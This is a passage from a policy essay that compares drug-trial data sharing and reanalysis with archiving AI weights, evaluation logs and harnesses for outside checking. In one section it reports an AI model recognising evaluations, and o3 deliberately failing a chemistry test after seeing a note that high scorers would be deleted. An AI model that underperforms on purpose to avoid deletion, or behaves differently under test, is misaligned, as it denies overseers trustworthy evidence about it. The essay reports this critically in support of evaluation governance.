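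Roche disagreed with the conclusions. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues published another analysis in *The Lancet*, funded by money Roche had given to a foundation. They used patient-level data from Roche's trials and found that among adults with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo.

The two teams disagreed largely about whom to count. Cochrane included everyone who had entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, partly because the drug might affect the antibody tests used to confirm influenza. Its approach also resembles ordinary practice, in which doctors often prescribe before knowing whether a patient has flu. Dobson's team wanted to know what the drug does for people who actually have flu. Both questions are reasonable, and the trial records cannot show which one should guide a government's purchase.

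### Asking for data from ordinary trials

Researchers chose to re-examine Study 329 and oseltamivir because they already had doubts about them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often trial reports are wrong. A better estimate requires a sample of trials chosen without regard to such doubts. Florian Naudet of the University of Rennes has worked on three studies of such samples.

In 2018 Naudet and colleagues surveyed 37 trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that required authors to share data on request. They obtained usable data for 17 trials and fully reproduced the main results of 14. They found errors in two others, but these did not change the conclusions. The article on the remaining trial described its methods too vaguely for them to repeat the analysis.

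The second study, *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, took a random sample of 62 from the 292 main studies behind European drug approvals between 2017 and 2019. Siebert and colleagues asked each sponsor for the patient-level data and the protocol. One researcher assembled the material, and another analysed it without seeing the company's results or its statistical plan. The first researcher and a colleague, neither of whom had taken part in the reanalysis, then compared its findings with the reported results. The team obtained data for ten of the 62 trials, after a median wait of 253 days, and reached the same conclusions on all 23 main outcomes in those ten.

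The third study, *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a rule could improve access to trial data. It compared trials from before and after July 2018, when the medical editors' committee began requiring a data-sharing statement, and found no improvement. However, only one of the ten journals had a policy that fully met the committee's requirements.

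| Trials | Sampled | Data obtained | Conclusion held |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* | 37 | 17 | 16, with one impossible to check |
| Main studies behind EU drug approvals | 62 | 10 | 10 |
| Surgical journals, before the rule | 65 | 2 | 2 |
| Surgical journals, after the rule | 65 | 2 | 2 |

In total, the researchers sampled 229 trials, obtained data for 31 and confirmed the main conclusion of 30. This is reassuring about the trials they could check, but even if those 30 were a random sample, a true failure rate of nearly 10% could plausibly produce no failures in so small a group.

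A reproduced result can also be a weak one. In one of the surgical trials, the outcome was missing for 115 of the 203 patients, and the original analysis included only the remaining 88. Bergeat's team repeated that analysis and got the same result. This confirmed the calculation but could not show whether the other 115 patients had done worse.

In *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data*, Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) found 37 published reanalyses, 13 of which (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original article about which patients to treat. Nine of those 13 suggested treating more patients. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams. The 35% is also a poor guide to how many trial reports contain errors, because many reanalyses used new methods or definitions and surprising results are easier to publish than confirmations.

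### Promises to share

Most investigators do not say that they will share their data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, examined 313,990 studies on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Investigators had answered yes to the question about sharing patient-level data in 10.3% of the studies and no in 42.6%. In the rest, they were undecided or had left the question blank. The 10.3% figure is probably too high, because the researchers included studies completed before the question existed only if the investigators had gone back to answer it.

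The share of yes answers rose from 7.7% for studies that began in 2018 to 13.7% for those that began in 2023. Companies were about twice as likely to answer yes as universities, charities and other non-federal funders (15.2% against 7.6%). The share was 23.1% for large late-stage trials, the kind on which drug approvals usually depend.

Authors who promise to share their data often do not. Chen's team cites a study of 1,792 articles whose authors had offered their data on request, but only 123 of them supplied usable data. In the surgical journals, five trials' authors had stated that they would share their data, but none answered the researchers' emails.

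Researchers who want to combine data from several trials seem to have more success obtaining it than those who want to check a single trial. Hunter, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibilities for receiving and using individual participant data*, cite a review in which such teams obtained 58% of the 2,745 datasets they requested. The process can still be slow; in another case the paper cites, the median wait was 88 days and each dataset took an average of 23 emails.

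### Why checks are rare and usually reassuring

Drug companies may report their main results accurately because they expect someone to check them. Many trials behind European approvals also go to the FDA, whose statisticians recalculate results from patient-level data, so reporting a false figure would be a serious risk. If the expectation of checks keeps reports accurate, an archive could be worth having even if outsiders seldom used it.

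There is little evidence for deterrence, though. None of these studies compared trials whose sponsors expected a check with similar trials whose sponsors did not. The surgical results also held up, even though most of those trials had no company funding and probably no regulator recalculating their results, so ordinary competence could explain much of the pattern.

Deterrence may also be limited to the documents a regulator reads. In Study 329, the efficacy figures in the company's report were correct, but the journal article presented them misleadingly. Kennedy makes a similar, more recent allegation in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, arguing from FDA documents that a leading psychiatric journal published a depression-drug trial as clearly positive even though the agency had judged it negative. An AI company could likewise show an auditor accurate logs but publish a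 flattering chart.

A second possibility is that companies share only the data they expect to survive a check. The European study cannot rule this out. Its 16% success rate counts the 52 trials without data as not reproducible. If all 52 would have passed, the rate would be 100%, and the sample can't show where the true rate falls between the two. Teams that want to pool data obtain it more often, which is consistent with selective sharing because their requests are less threatening, but these teams may also offer authorship in return.

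Surgeons gave fairly mundane reasons for refusing. Of the 11 who declined, five said they lacked ethics approval to share, and others did not understand the project or were already sharing with another team. Four more agreed but never sent anything. However, 100 of the 119 teams that had made no statement about sharing never replied, and they may have had weak results or just been too busy to answer. A checker who could pick trials at random and compel teams to hand over their data could find out. FDA reviewers come close to having this power for new drugs, and some economics journals require authors to deposit data and code as a condition of publication.

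Checking is also underfunded, and the evidence for this is more direct. By late 2019 the three main sharing platforms listed about 8,000 trials. Siebert's team found 88 resulting publications, three of which were reanalyses of the original results. One was a reanalysis of Study 329, another suggested that a trial of inhaled drugs had overestimated their benefit, and the third agreed with the original. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* cites a similar pattern at a US government repository, where only 2 of 172 data requests were to reproduce a result.

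Academics have little to gain from spending a year confirming a published result, and most checks will do only that if most published results hold. The statisticians behind a British trial of badger culling argued that routinely repeating analyses independently would misuse scarce expertise, although a later reanalysis of their own data produced substantially different results.

The occasional failure can be serious enough to justify the expense. A 2018 trial reported benefits from a programme to help people manage chronic lung disease. While using the data for another purpose, its authors discovered that a coding error had swapped the two groups and that the programme had done harm. They retracted the article ten months after publication. An outsider with the data and code might have caught the mistake sooner, but only if they had a reason to look.

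Individual cases therefore support the first premise well, though nobody knows how common serious misreporting is. The second premise is only partly true. Outsiders need access to records to check them, but they have done very few checks with the thousands of datasets available. They would probably neglect an AI archive too unless somebody paid them to use it.

### When the reanalyst is wrong

Outside checkers can also mislead. Hollis, Fletcher and colleagues (2016) warn in *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data* that some checkers may want to refute the original analysis, and that a false alarm could frighten patients away from a useful drug. The risk is real, although most of these authors worked for drug companies, which have an obvious interest in the warning.

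Their main remedy is for reanalysts to finalize a written plan, of the kind YODA asks for, before opening the data, and preferably to publish it. Reanalysts should then recalculate the trial's main result to make sure they understand the dataset. If de-identification prevents an exact match, the company can run its original analysis on the shared version for comparison. Reanalysts should also label anything they add later.

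A reanalysis plan can still be biased, because whoever writes it usually knows the published result. To reduce this risk, Siebert's team withheld the reports from the analyst, who worked from the protocol and registered a plan for each trial. Another safeguard is to give the same data to several teams. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes five teams of doctoral students who separately reanalysed a German trial of rectal cancer treatment. Most of the teams reproduced its key findings. The exercise took eight months to prepare, and the original investigators supplied the data and explained their decisions.

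These safeguards work only if the original researchers also made a plan. In Study 329, outsiders could use the protocol to tell the intended measures from those added later. An AI company would need to file a similar document before testing a model, stating which tests, settings and number of runs would count. Without one, both the company and its critics could pick whichever scores in the logs supported their case.

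## Which drug record each AI artefact resembles

The third premise is that AI artefacts can serve the same purpose as trial records. Drug regulators hold several kinds of record about the same product and treat them very differently, so the premise can be true of some artefacts but not others. Evaluation logs closely resemble patient-level data. Model weights are more like the drug itself, and the training corpus and recipe are more like its manufacturing instructions.

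### Evidence, product and recipe

Evaluation logs resemble patient-level trial data. Each log entry records a model's attempt at one task, much as each row of patient data records what happened to one person in a trial. In both cases, the published figure summarises these records, and somebody has to interpret the raw material before counting it, by coding a side effect in a trial or marking an answer in an AI test. A checker with complete transcripts could re-mark a benchmark much as Le Noury and colleagues recoded the side effects in Study 329. Logs may be easier to share because most contain no patient data, though some contain dangerous material, such as answers about pathogens.

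The match is worse for missing records. In *An FDA for AI?*, which examines whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that a drug company can hardly hide a trial. Any drug under study in the US needs a registered status with the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the trial too. An AI company can run a test overnight on its own computers and tell nobody, so outsiders may not be able to tell that a log is missing.

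The company sells access to the weights, so their counterpart is the drug substance, which laboratories keep as reserve samples in bioequivalence studies. Stored weights would identify the tested product better than stored pills do, because a file doesn't lose strength with age and matching hashes show that two copies are identical, whereas a chemist can only compare ingredients. But unlike a stolen bottle of pills, a stolen weights file can be copied any number of times, and each copy is a working product. Weights therefore also resemble a drug's exact formula, which the FDA doesn't disclose.

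The training corpus and recipe correspond to the manufacturing file. A European drug application puts quality and manufacturing in a separate module from clinical study reports, and regulators treat the two differently. When regulators first agreed on guidance about what counts as commercially confidential, the trade magazine PharmTech reported that the exceptions to disclosure would mainly concern quality and manufacturing. Commenting on a revision of that guidance, the industry body EFPIA (2024) asked regulators to consider withholding the entire manufacturing module and several summaries, but did not include the clinical study reports in that list.

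The American rule makes a similar distinction. The 2001 edition of FDA's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application* makes some material public as soon as the agency approves a drug, including a summary of the safety and effectiveness data and reports of adverse reactions without patients' names. Manufacturing methods and quality control procedures can be released only if the company has abandoned the product and they are no longer a trade secret.

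The FDA also lets a drug company's application rely on a supplier's secret process. The supplier can file the process with the agency as a "drug master file" and give the drug company written permission to cite it, which does not by itself entitle the company to read the file. Outside suppliers that sell data to AI developers could file descriptions of it with a regulator on similar terms.

A training run differs greatly from a factory in that the corpus may contain the test questions. The corpus is therefore part of the evidence about a model's score as well as part of the record of how the model was made.

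The drug-trial precedent supports a separate rule for each artefact. Officials could examine the evaluation logs, and so could approved researchers if the company agreed. Someone other than the company would hold the weights, mainly to establish which model the company had tested. Only officials could read the training data and recipe. A single set of access rules would either expose the recipe or keep researchers from seeing the logs.

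### Why disclosure costs a drug company less

Drug companies can disclose their evidence partly because the law protects their sales in other ways. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, in exchange for a public description of it. A rival can therefore learn from the patent exactly which molecule it covers, but has no right to sell it. A new US patent lasts 20 years from filing, according to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, although part of that time usually passes before the drug goes on sale.

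Regulators also grant periods of exclusivity separate from patents. Data exclusivity temporarily stops a generic maker from relying on the original company's trials. The generic maker could run its own trials, but *Drug Pricing and the Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) notes that the expense usually rules this out. Marketing exclusivity is stricter, because the regulator cannot approve the same product for the same use even if a rival has its own data.

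| Product | Length of protection | What a rival cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| US: drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years | Apply for approval using the original data (4 years if it challenges a patent) |
| US: change to an approved drug that needed new trials | 3 years | Win approval for that change using the original data |
| US: drug for a rare disease | 7 years | Win approval for the same drug and disease, with limited exceptions |
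| US: biological drug | 12 years | Win approval for a close copy, or apply for it in the first 4 years |
| EU: existing law | 8 years for data, 10 for sales | Use the original data for 8 years, or sell a generic for 10 (11 if the original gains an important new use) |
| EU: new law | 8 years for data, 9 for sales | Use the original data for 8 years, or sell a generic for 9, with extensions |

The new European terms are part of a reform of EU drug law that, according to EPTRI, enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it applies only from December 2028. The Council of the EU's *The pharma package* puts the maximum protection at 11 years. The law firm CMS says a voucher for companies that develop certain antimicrobials could add a twelfth. The European Commission had wanted to cut data protection from eight years to six, and CMS reports considerable resistance from industry, which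 suggests that companies value these years highly.

If EMA publishes a company's study report two years after approving its drug, a generic maker can read the full report but cannot use the trials in a European application for another six years. This protection binds only regulators in the jurisdiction that grants it, so the report might be more useful to an applicant elsewhere.

The FDA makes a drug's safety and effectiveness data available on request once it could approve the first generic, unless the company shows extraordinary circumstances. By then the original company has less to lose from disclosure. The agency still treats patient-level data as confidential. AI companies could open their logs on a similar timetable, perhaps when a successor replaces the model. For Fable 5.1, that would have meant a wait of less than ten weeks.

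AI companies rely mainly on secrecy to protect their models. US trade-secret law covers a wide range of information, including programs and codes, but the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, as the law firm Finnegan (2022) explains. Publishing the weights would permanently end their secrecy, but a confidential deposit is probably compatible with the legal requirement. The FDA already receives trade secrets from drug companies, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) bars it from releasing them to the public.

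Data exclusivity would be difficult to enforce for AI companies. A drug regulator enforces it by turning down applications, which works because nobody can lawfully sell a generic without approval. A rival with a copied weights file could start running it the same day, privately or in another country, without applying to anyone. A generic maker that has read a study report still has to manufacture the drug and show that it is equivalent.

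Fagan argues in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* that when billions of dollars depend on a late-stage trial, the company has powerful reasons to conceal a bad result, and that only robust enforcement would change its behaviour. Patents protect the company against copying, but don't spare it the embarrassment of a failed trial. An AI company with disappointing evaluation logs is in much the same position, so its objection to showing them deserves less sympathy than its objection to releasing the weights, though rivals could learn something from detailed transcripts.

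### Where the match strains

Once a drug is on sale, its critics can get it without the maker's cooperation. A university hospital can buy the pills and, with the usual ethical and regulatory permissions, run a new trial. After the patent expires, other manufacturers can supply the drug too. By contrast, outsiders can test a proprietary AI model only while the company sells access to it. Drug regulators have had little reason to make companies supply their critics, so the precedent offers little guidance on whether outsiders should be able to run archived weights. Any case for that has to rest on the problem of models disappearing.

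Scope is a bigger difficulty. A trial typically tests a drug for one disease, at stated doses, in a defined group of patients, and approval for another disease requires more evidence. Regulators also know roughly which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have established measurements and statistics. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and nobody has a comparable list of what could go wrong. A complete log of 2,500 exam questions shows in detail how the model handled them, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave as, say, a hospital's scheduling agent.

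This contrast is easy to exaggerate. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes the FDA's history as full of value-laden disputes about how to measure a drug's effects. An archive also only has to support the claims a company makes. If the claim is a score on one exam, the log of that exam is the right evidence. The log's narrow scope becomes a problem when the company, or anyone else, treats the score as proof of something broader.

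The harness makes it harder to define the product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a molecule is an identifiable unit, so a regulator can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Developers and customers can modify a model by training it further or surrounding it with new software, and either change can alter its risks. It is unclear how much modification produces a new model, or how far test results for one version apply to another. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, and their scores differed noticeably.

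The harness most resembles the trial protocol together with the laboratory methods used to analyse the drug. Dose is only a partial parallel, because a trial report can state a dose in a few words. The FDA's rule makes both the protocol and the laboratory methods available after approval, with exceptions for trade secrets. The precedent therefore supports disclosing harnesses by default and requiring a company that wants to withhold part of one to explain why.

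A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, but O'Brien also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score.

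Trials have a milder version of this problem, because patients and doctors may act differently when they know they are in a trial, but the drug itself works the same way. Investigators reduce the problem by hiding who received the drug and who received the placebo. An evaluation log can be complete and accurate and still be misleading, because the model behaved differently under test. The recorded reasoning exposed o3's behaviour, but a checker cannot count on this when models' reasoning so rarely mentions that a task might be a test. With the weights, a checker could remove the clues that make a task look artificial and see whether the behaviour changes, or study the model's internal activity during the task.

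AI tests are easier to rerun than drug trials. Nobody can repeat a trial on the same patients, because they have since aged, recovered or taken other drugs. Each patient in an ordinary trial also receives either the drug or the placebo, so investigators never see how that person would have fared on the other. A checker can start a model from exactly the same state as often as necessary and change only one sentence of the prompt.

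Repetition matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, a log of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. A checker who can run the model 3,000 more times cuts the chance of missing the behaviour to about 5%. A drug company would need thousands of new patients for the same improvement. Rerunning the Navier–Stokes work could cost millions of dollars, but most benchmarks are far smaller.

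### Logs without weights, and weights without logs

Suppose a company announces that its new model averaged 65% over five runs of a science exam, refused 99% of dangerous requests, and solved an open problem without help from staff. Two years later, after the company has retired the model, someone questions these claims.

In one version of the story, the company has perfect logs but has deleted the weights. In the other, it has the weights, safeguards and test questions but no logs, so it has no record of the settings.

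| Claim | Perfect logs, no weights | Weights, no logs |
|---|---|---|
| The model averaged 65% over five runs | A checker can recalculate it | A rerun gives a new score, but cannot show what the original runs produced |
| Staff did not help it solve the problem | A checker can look for their interventions | Nobody can check |
| It refuses 99% of dangerous requests | A checker can confirm this for the requests in the test | A checker can try new requests |
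| It would do as well on a different exam | Nobody can check | A checker can set one |
| The company tested the same model that it sold | Nobody can check, because there is no file to compare | Nobody can check, because there is no record of which version took the test |

The company with perfect logs can defend its account of past tests. A checker can count the runs, mark the answers more strictly and find out whether the 65% left out a poor sixth run. But the logs can't show how the model would respond to new tests, so checkers may never find out whether it refused dangerous requests only because it recognised the test.

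If a company keeps only the weights, a checker can rerun the evaluation but cannot establish how the company got its original result. Suppose the rerun gives 61%, lower than the company reported. The company may have exaggerated, or it may have used a larger token limit or a more lenient marker, and nobody can tell which without the original settings. The problem is worse for safety findings. If a new test shows the model deceiving its user, the checker has discovered something important about the model, but cannot show whether the company saw the same behaviour before release and kept quiet. Similarly, anyone could have run another trial of paroxetine in adolescents after Study 329, but only the original records could show how the drug company had coded the side effects.

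A company can show that it tested the model it sold only if it keeps both the weights and the evaluation logs. If each log included a hash of the weights in use, a custodian could check it against the archived weights without running the model. A dishonest company could log the wrong hash, so the custodian could also rerun a sample of the logged tasks under the recorded settings and see whether the archived model produces similar answers.

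## Archiving evaluation logs

A checker can rerun a logged task only if the log records the conditions of the original run, and published results rarely include enough detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had published comparable results, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported none.

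The companies may well have the missing settings on file. If so, a duty to archive logs would mostly require them to keep what their software already records.

### What a usable log contains

The log should let a stranger work out what the company tested, under what conditions, and how each answer became a mark.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and snapshot, a hash of the weights, and the safeguards in place |
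| Harness | Name, version and configuration, including tools, memory, and time and token limits |
| Prompts | The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task) and the task prompt, word for word |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum output, and the random seed if there is one |
| Task set | Version, a list of every task, and the reason for leaving any out |
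| Attempts | Every run, including failures, retries and discarded runs, with its start time and why it ended |
| Transcript | Each model output, tool call and tool reply, in order |
| Grader | The marking code or judge model, with its version, instructions and decisions |
| Scores | A mark for each attempt, and the formula for the total |

An honest log can still contain many retries. Arjmandi (2026) planned 800 runs of coding agents for *Harness or Model?*, but the log has 891 entries. The extra 91 were retries, many of them made after problems with the study's own accounts, such as running out of credit. Eight planned runs never produced anything to score. A reader who saw only the 792 final scores could not judge whether the retries were legitimate.

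Why a run ended can also change its score. In Arjmandi's study, 81 runs hit the 20-minute time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a working solution. An early plan was to count timeouts as failures, but the study scored whatever code existed when time ran out. Both rules are defensible, and anyone checking the results can apply either one if they have the log.

Raw records also allowed Arjmandi to correct a serious mistake. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, overstated the cost of some runs five- to eightfold because the software misread how different companies' tools count text that a model has already processed. Arjmandi recalculated every cost from the record of each turn, which would have been impossible with only the totals, and published a correction in September.

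The grader's records matter because the answer key may be wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read logs from τ-Bench Airline, which tests a model as an airline's customer service agent. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the policy the model had to follow. Their score counts a task only if the model would solve it five times out of five. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the average score for 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of the researchers work for organisations that make log-reading tools and so have an interest in the practice, but another team had already reported many of the same faults.

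Kirgis's team also used the transcripts to measure how often simulated customers talked a model into breaking the airline's policy, for example by granting a refund it should have refused. The score did not measure this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but customers were about four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Log formats and shared stores

Much of this recording is already automatic. Inspect, a free testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute, logs the task, the model, the generation settings, every sample with its answer and score, and the number of tokens used. By default it saves a compact file that needs suitable software to open. It can also save plain text, which takes up much more space but is probably safer for an archive that has to last for decades.

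Inspect changes often, so the log needs to include the software's version number. UK AISI released version 0.3.285 on 25 October 2026, and a later release fixed a bug that made truncated logs look empty. Someone checking logs with the older software might have concluded that a damaged file recorded no runs.

Other frameworks write incompatible logs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a common format and a public store for results. Each entry records who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and tool calls. Converters translate logs from Inspect and two other widely used frameworks, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. By May 2026 the store held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 formats. Contributors cannot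 alter an accepted entry, so corrections stay visible.

Converting a log can lose information, so an archive should keep the original file too. The research organisation Transluce has a tool, Docent, that imports Inspect logs and similarly stores the raw score data beside its own tidied version.

The common format serves roughly the same purpose for AI tests as the CDISC standards do for trial data, but its use is voluntary, so many entries lack detail. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, and only 27% include the name of the service that ran the model.

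Detailed logs can explain why a rerun gives different results. Batzner's team reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared each answer with the official log. In one test, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows. In another, the official log showed blank answers and a score of zero for a model called Pythia, while the rerun produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. From the total scores alone, both problems would have looked like differences in ability. The team could not trace every discrepancy, partly because the original logs lacked details of how HELM's operators had run the models.

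### Same model, different setup

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the model reached this score only with a special setup. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes figures from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test.

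The two setups differ in what information they carry forward. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the standard harness as one that carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

Two earlier OpenAI models showed similar gaps. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for keeping the reasoning and condensing the history. ARC Prize replied that a single standard setup keeps comparisons fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.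 OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The adapter is closer to the real product because customers can use OpenAI's models with these memory features, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the adapter's role, because the adapter doesn't solve any puzzles itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained far from a perfect score with much the same features. Still, a log that recorded "GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, 100%" and omitted the harness would mislead anyone who tried to repeat the result.

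Companies have also reported scores on different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks drawn from real software projects. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and later models on all 500. OpenAI used a subset of 477 from its o3-mini model onwards. A model that solves 350 of those 477 tasks scores 73.4%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 70.0%, if it failed the other 23, to 74.6%, if it solved them all. Differences between leading models are often smaller than that range.

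The number of runs averaged to produce a score has also varied. Anthropic averaged 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 but five for Opus 4.7, while Google averaged ten for Gemini 3. If each company published its result on every task, anyone could recalculate the scores using only the tasks they had in common. The 489-task and 477-task sets must share at least 466 tasks.

Changing the harness doesn't always matter this much. In Arjmandi's study, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's own harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Chance could easily explain both differences. But the Opus average combined two opposite results. In Anthropic's harness, Opus did 9.0 points worse on tasks from private software projects and 23.7 points better on programming-contest problems than in the neutral one. Arjmandi noticed this split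 only after seeing the data, and the contest group had just 19 problems, so the pattern may not hold up. Even so, it is hard to predict when the harness will matter, and recording it takes almost no effort.

### Comparing a rerun task by task

Suppose a company reports that its model solved 310 of 500 tasks, but the model solves only 285 when an outsider reruns the evaluation. The outsider needs to know whether chance alone could plausibly have produced this gap of five percentage points.

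With only the totals, the outsider has to treat the runs as two separate samples. The variance of each total is the number of tasks times the share solved times the share failed. That gives 500 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 118, for the company's run and 500 × 0.57 × 0.43, or about 123, for the rerun. The variances sum to about 240, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of 240, or about 15.5 tasks. The 25-task gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, so most statisticians would not call it evidence of a real difference.

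Now suppose both logs give a mark for each task.

| | Rerun solved it | Rerun failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's run solved it | 265 | 45 | 310 |
| Company's run failed it | 20 | 170 | 190 |
| Total | 285 | 215 | 500 |

The runs agree on 435 tasks, so only the other 65 contribute to the gap. If the two setups were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour the rerun as the company, and the standard error of losses minus gains would be the square root of 65, or about 8.1. The observed difference of 25 is 3.1 times that, and a result that extreme would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

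The first calculation is less sensitive because it allows for one run getting easier tasks by chance. That cannot have happened here, because both runs used the same 500 tasks.

Results for individual tasks can also clear a company of suspicion. If the rerun had failed 145 tasks that the first run passed, and passed 120 that the first run failed, the totals would still be 25 tasks apart, but the paired difference would be only 1.5 standard errors. The model would be erratic, and the gap would be weak evidence that anything had changed between the runs.

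The coin-toss assumption fails if one event affects many tasks at once. A server fault during the rerun could cause 40 of the 45 losses, and the test would wrongly count each as independent evidence. A result of 3.1 also does not show what caused the gap. To find out, the checker has to read the 45 transcripts, where a shared cause such as a shorter time limit might be obvious.

The paired test needs only a list of task numbers with a pass or fail beside each, which reveals neither the questions nor the model's answers. Companies could publish such lists for most of their benchmarks without disclosing anything sensitive.

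### Five transcripts from each test

The EU already has a rule on showing regulators part of a log, in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code or in another way.

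The code published at artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a company that signs it to send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a serious risk. The company must supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks.

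Five random transcripts are a small sample. If a tenth of all the transcripts contain some fault, such as a model finding the answers online, the AI Office would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing it at least once. It would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance, or 299 if the fault were in one transcript in a hundred.

A fault that affects every evaluation is more likely to appear in the samples. Five samples from each of ten evaluations make 50 transcripts, and at least one of them would almost certainly show a fault present in a tenth of runs. But the reader still has to recognise it. Kirgis's team found the faulty airline tasks partly by looking for tasks that nearly every model failed and that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Five transcripts from a single model could not have revealed that pattern.

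The right to ask for more is therefore the most valuable part of the rule. It also gives companies a reason to keep complete logs, although the code's ten-year retention duty covers only a detailed description of the evaluations. The rule helps outside researchers much less, because the AI Office must keep the essentially unredacted report it receives confidential, and the public gets at most a summary from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information. The samples come only from tests relevant to severe, large-scale risks, so a company's score on an ordinary coding benchmark would usually fall outside the rule.

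### Runs that never reach the log

A company can log its best run accurately and leave out seven others. In the worked example, the two runs disagreed on 65 tasks. If that were the normal amount of disagreement between identical runs, a single score would vary by about 5.7 tasks either way. The best of eight runs would then beat the average by about eight tasks, or 1.6 percentage points.

A dishonest company could also use a language model to invent plausible transcripts, and a custodian might catch this only by rerunning some tasks on the archived weights. Even an accurate log covers only the behaviour that was tested.

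Advance registration is a partial remedy for missing runs. The company files a public plan before testing, much as a trial's sponsor registers its protocol. The plan might specify five runs on all 500 tasks, the harness and effort setting, and that the reported score will be the average of all five runs. If the archive later contains only three runs, anyone can see that two are missing.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for such a plan. Researchers specify the exact model version, full prompts, retry limits, scoring method and rules for excluding answers, and they disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, depending on the model,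 the wording and other reasonable choices, so a researcher who reported only one version could have supported almost any conclusion about anchoring.

The ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench results suggest that ordinary benchmarks leave quite a lot of room for such choices. Vaccaro, who is mainly concerned with experiments on how AI agents behave, thinks benchmarks leave less room than those experiments do because their questions and scoring are fixed.

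A company could evade registration more easily in AI than in medicine, because it could run a test privately, see the score and then register the plan. Registering before training ends would help, since the final model would not yet exist, but the company could still try the test on earlier snapshots. Under a stricter rule, an outsider would write the questions and release them only after the company had registered.

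The registry also needs to be public and outside the researcher's control. Arjmandi's August paper described its design as preregistered, but the September revision withdrew that description. The hypotheses had been in the project's own code repository, and the dated files on an outside research platform were private and described a different comparison. The June plan listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but by August the study was testing Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A registry for AI tests would therefore have to accept amendments, with a date and a reason for each.

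### Reasons to withhold logs

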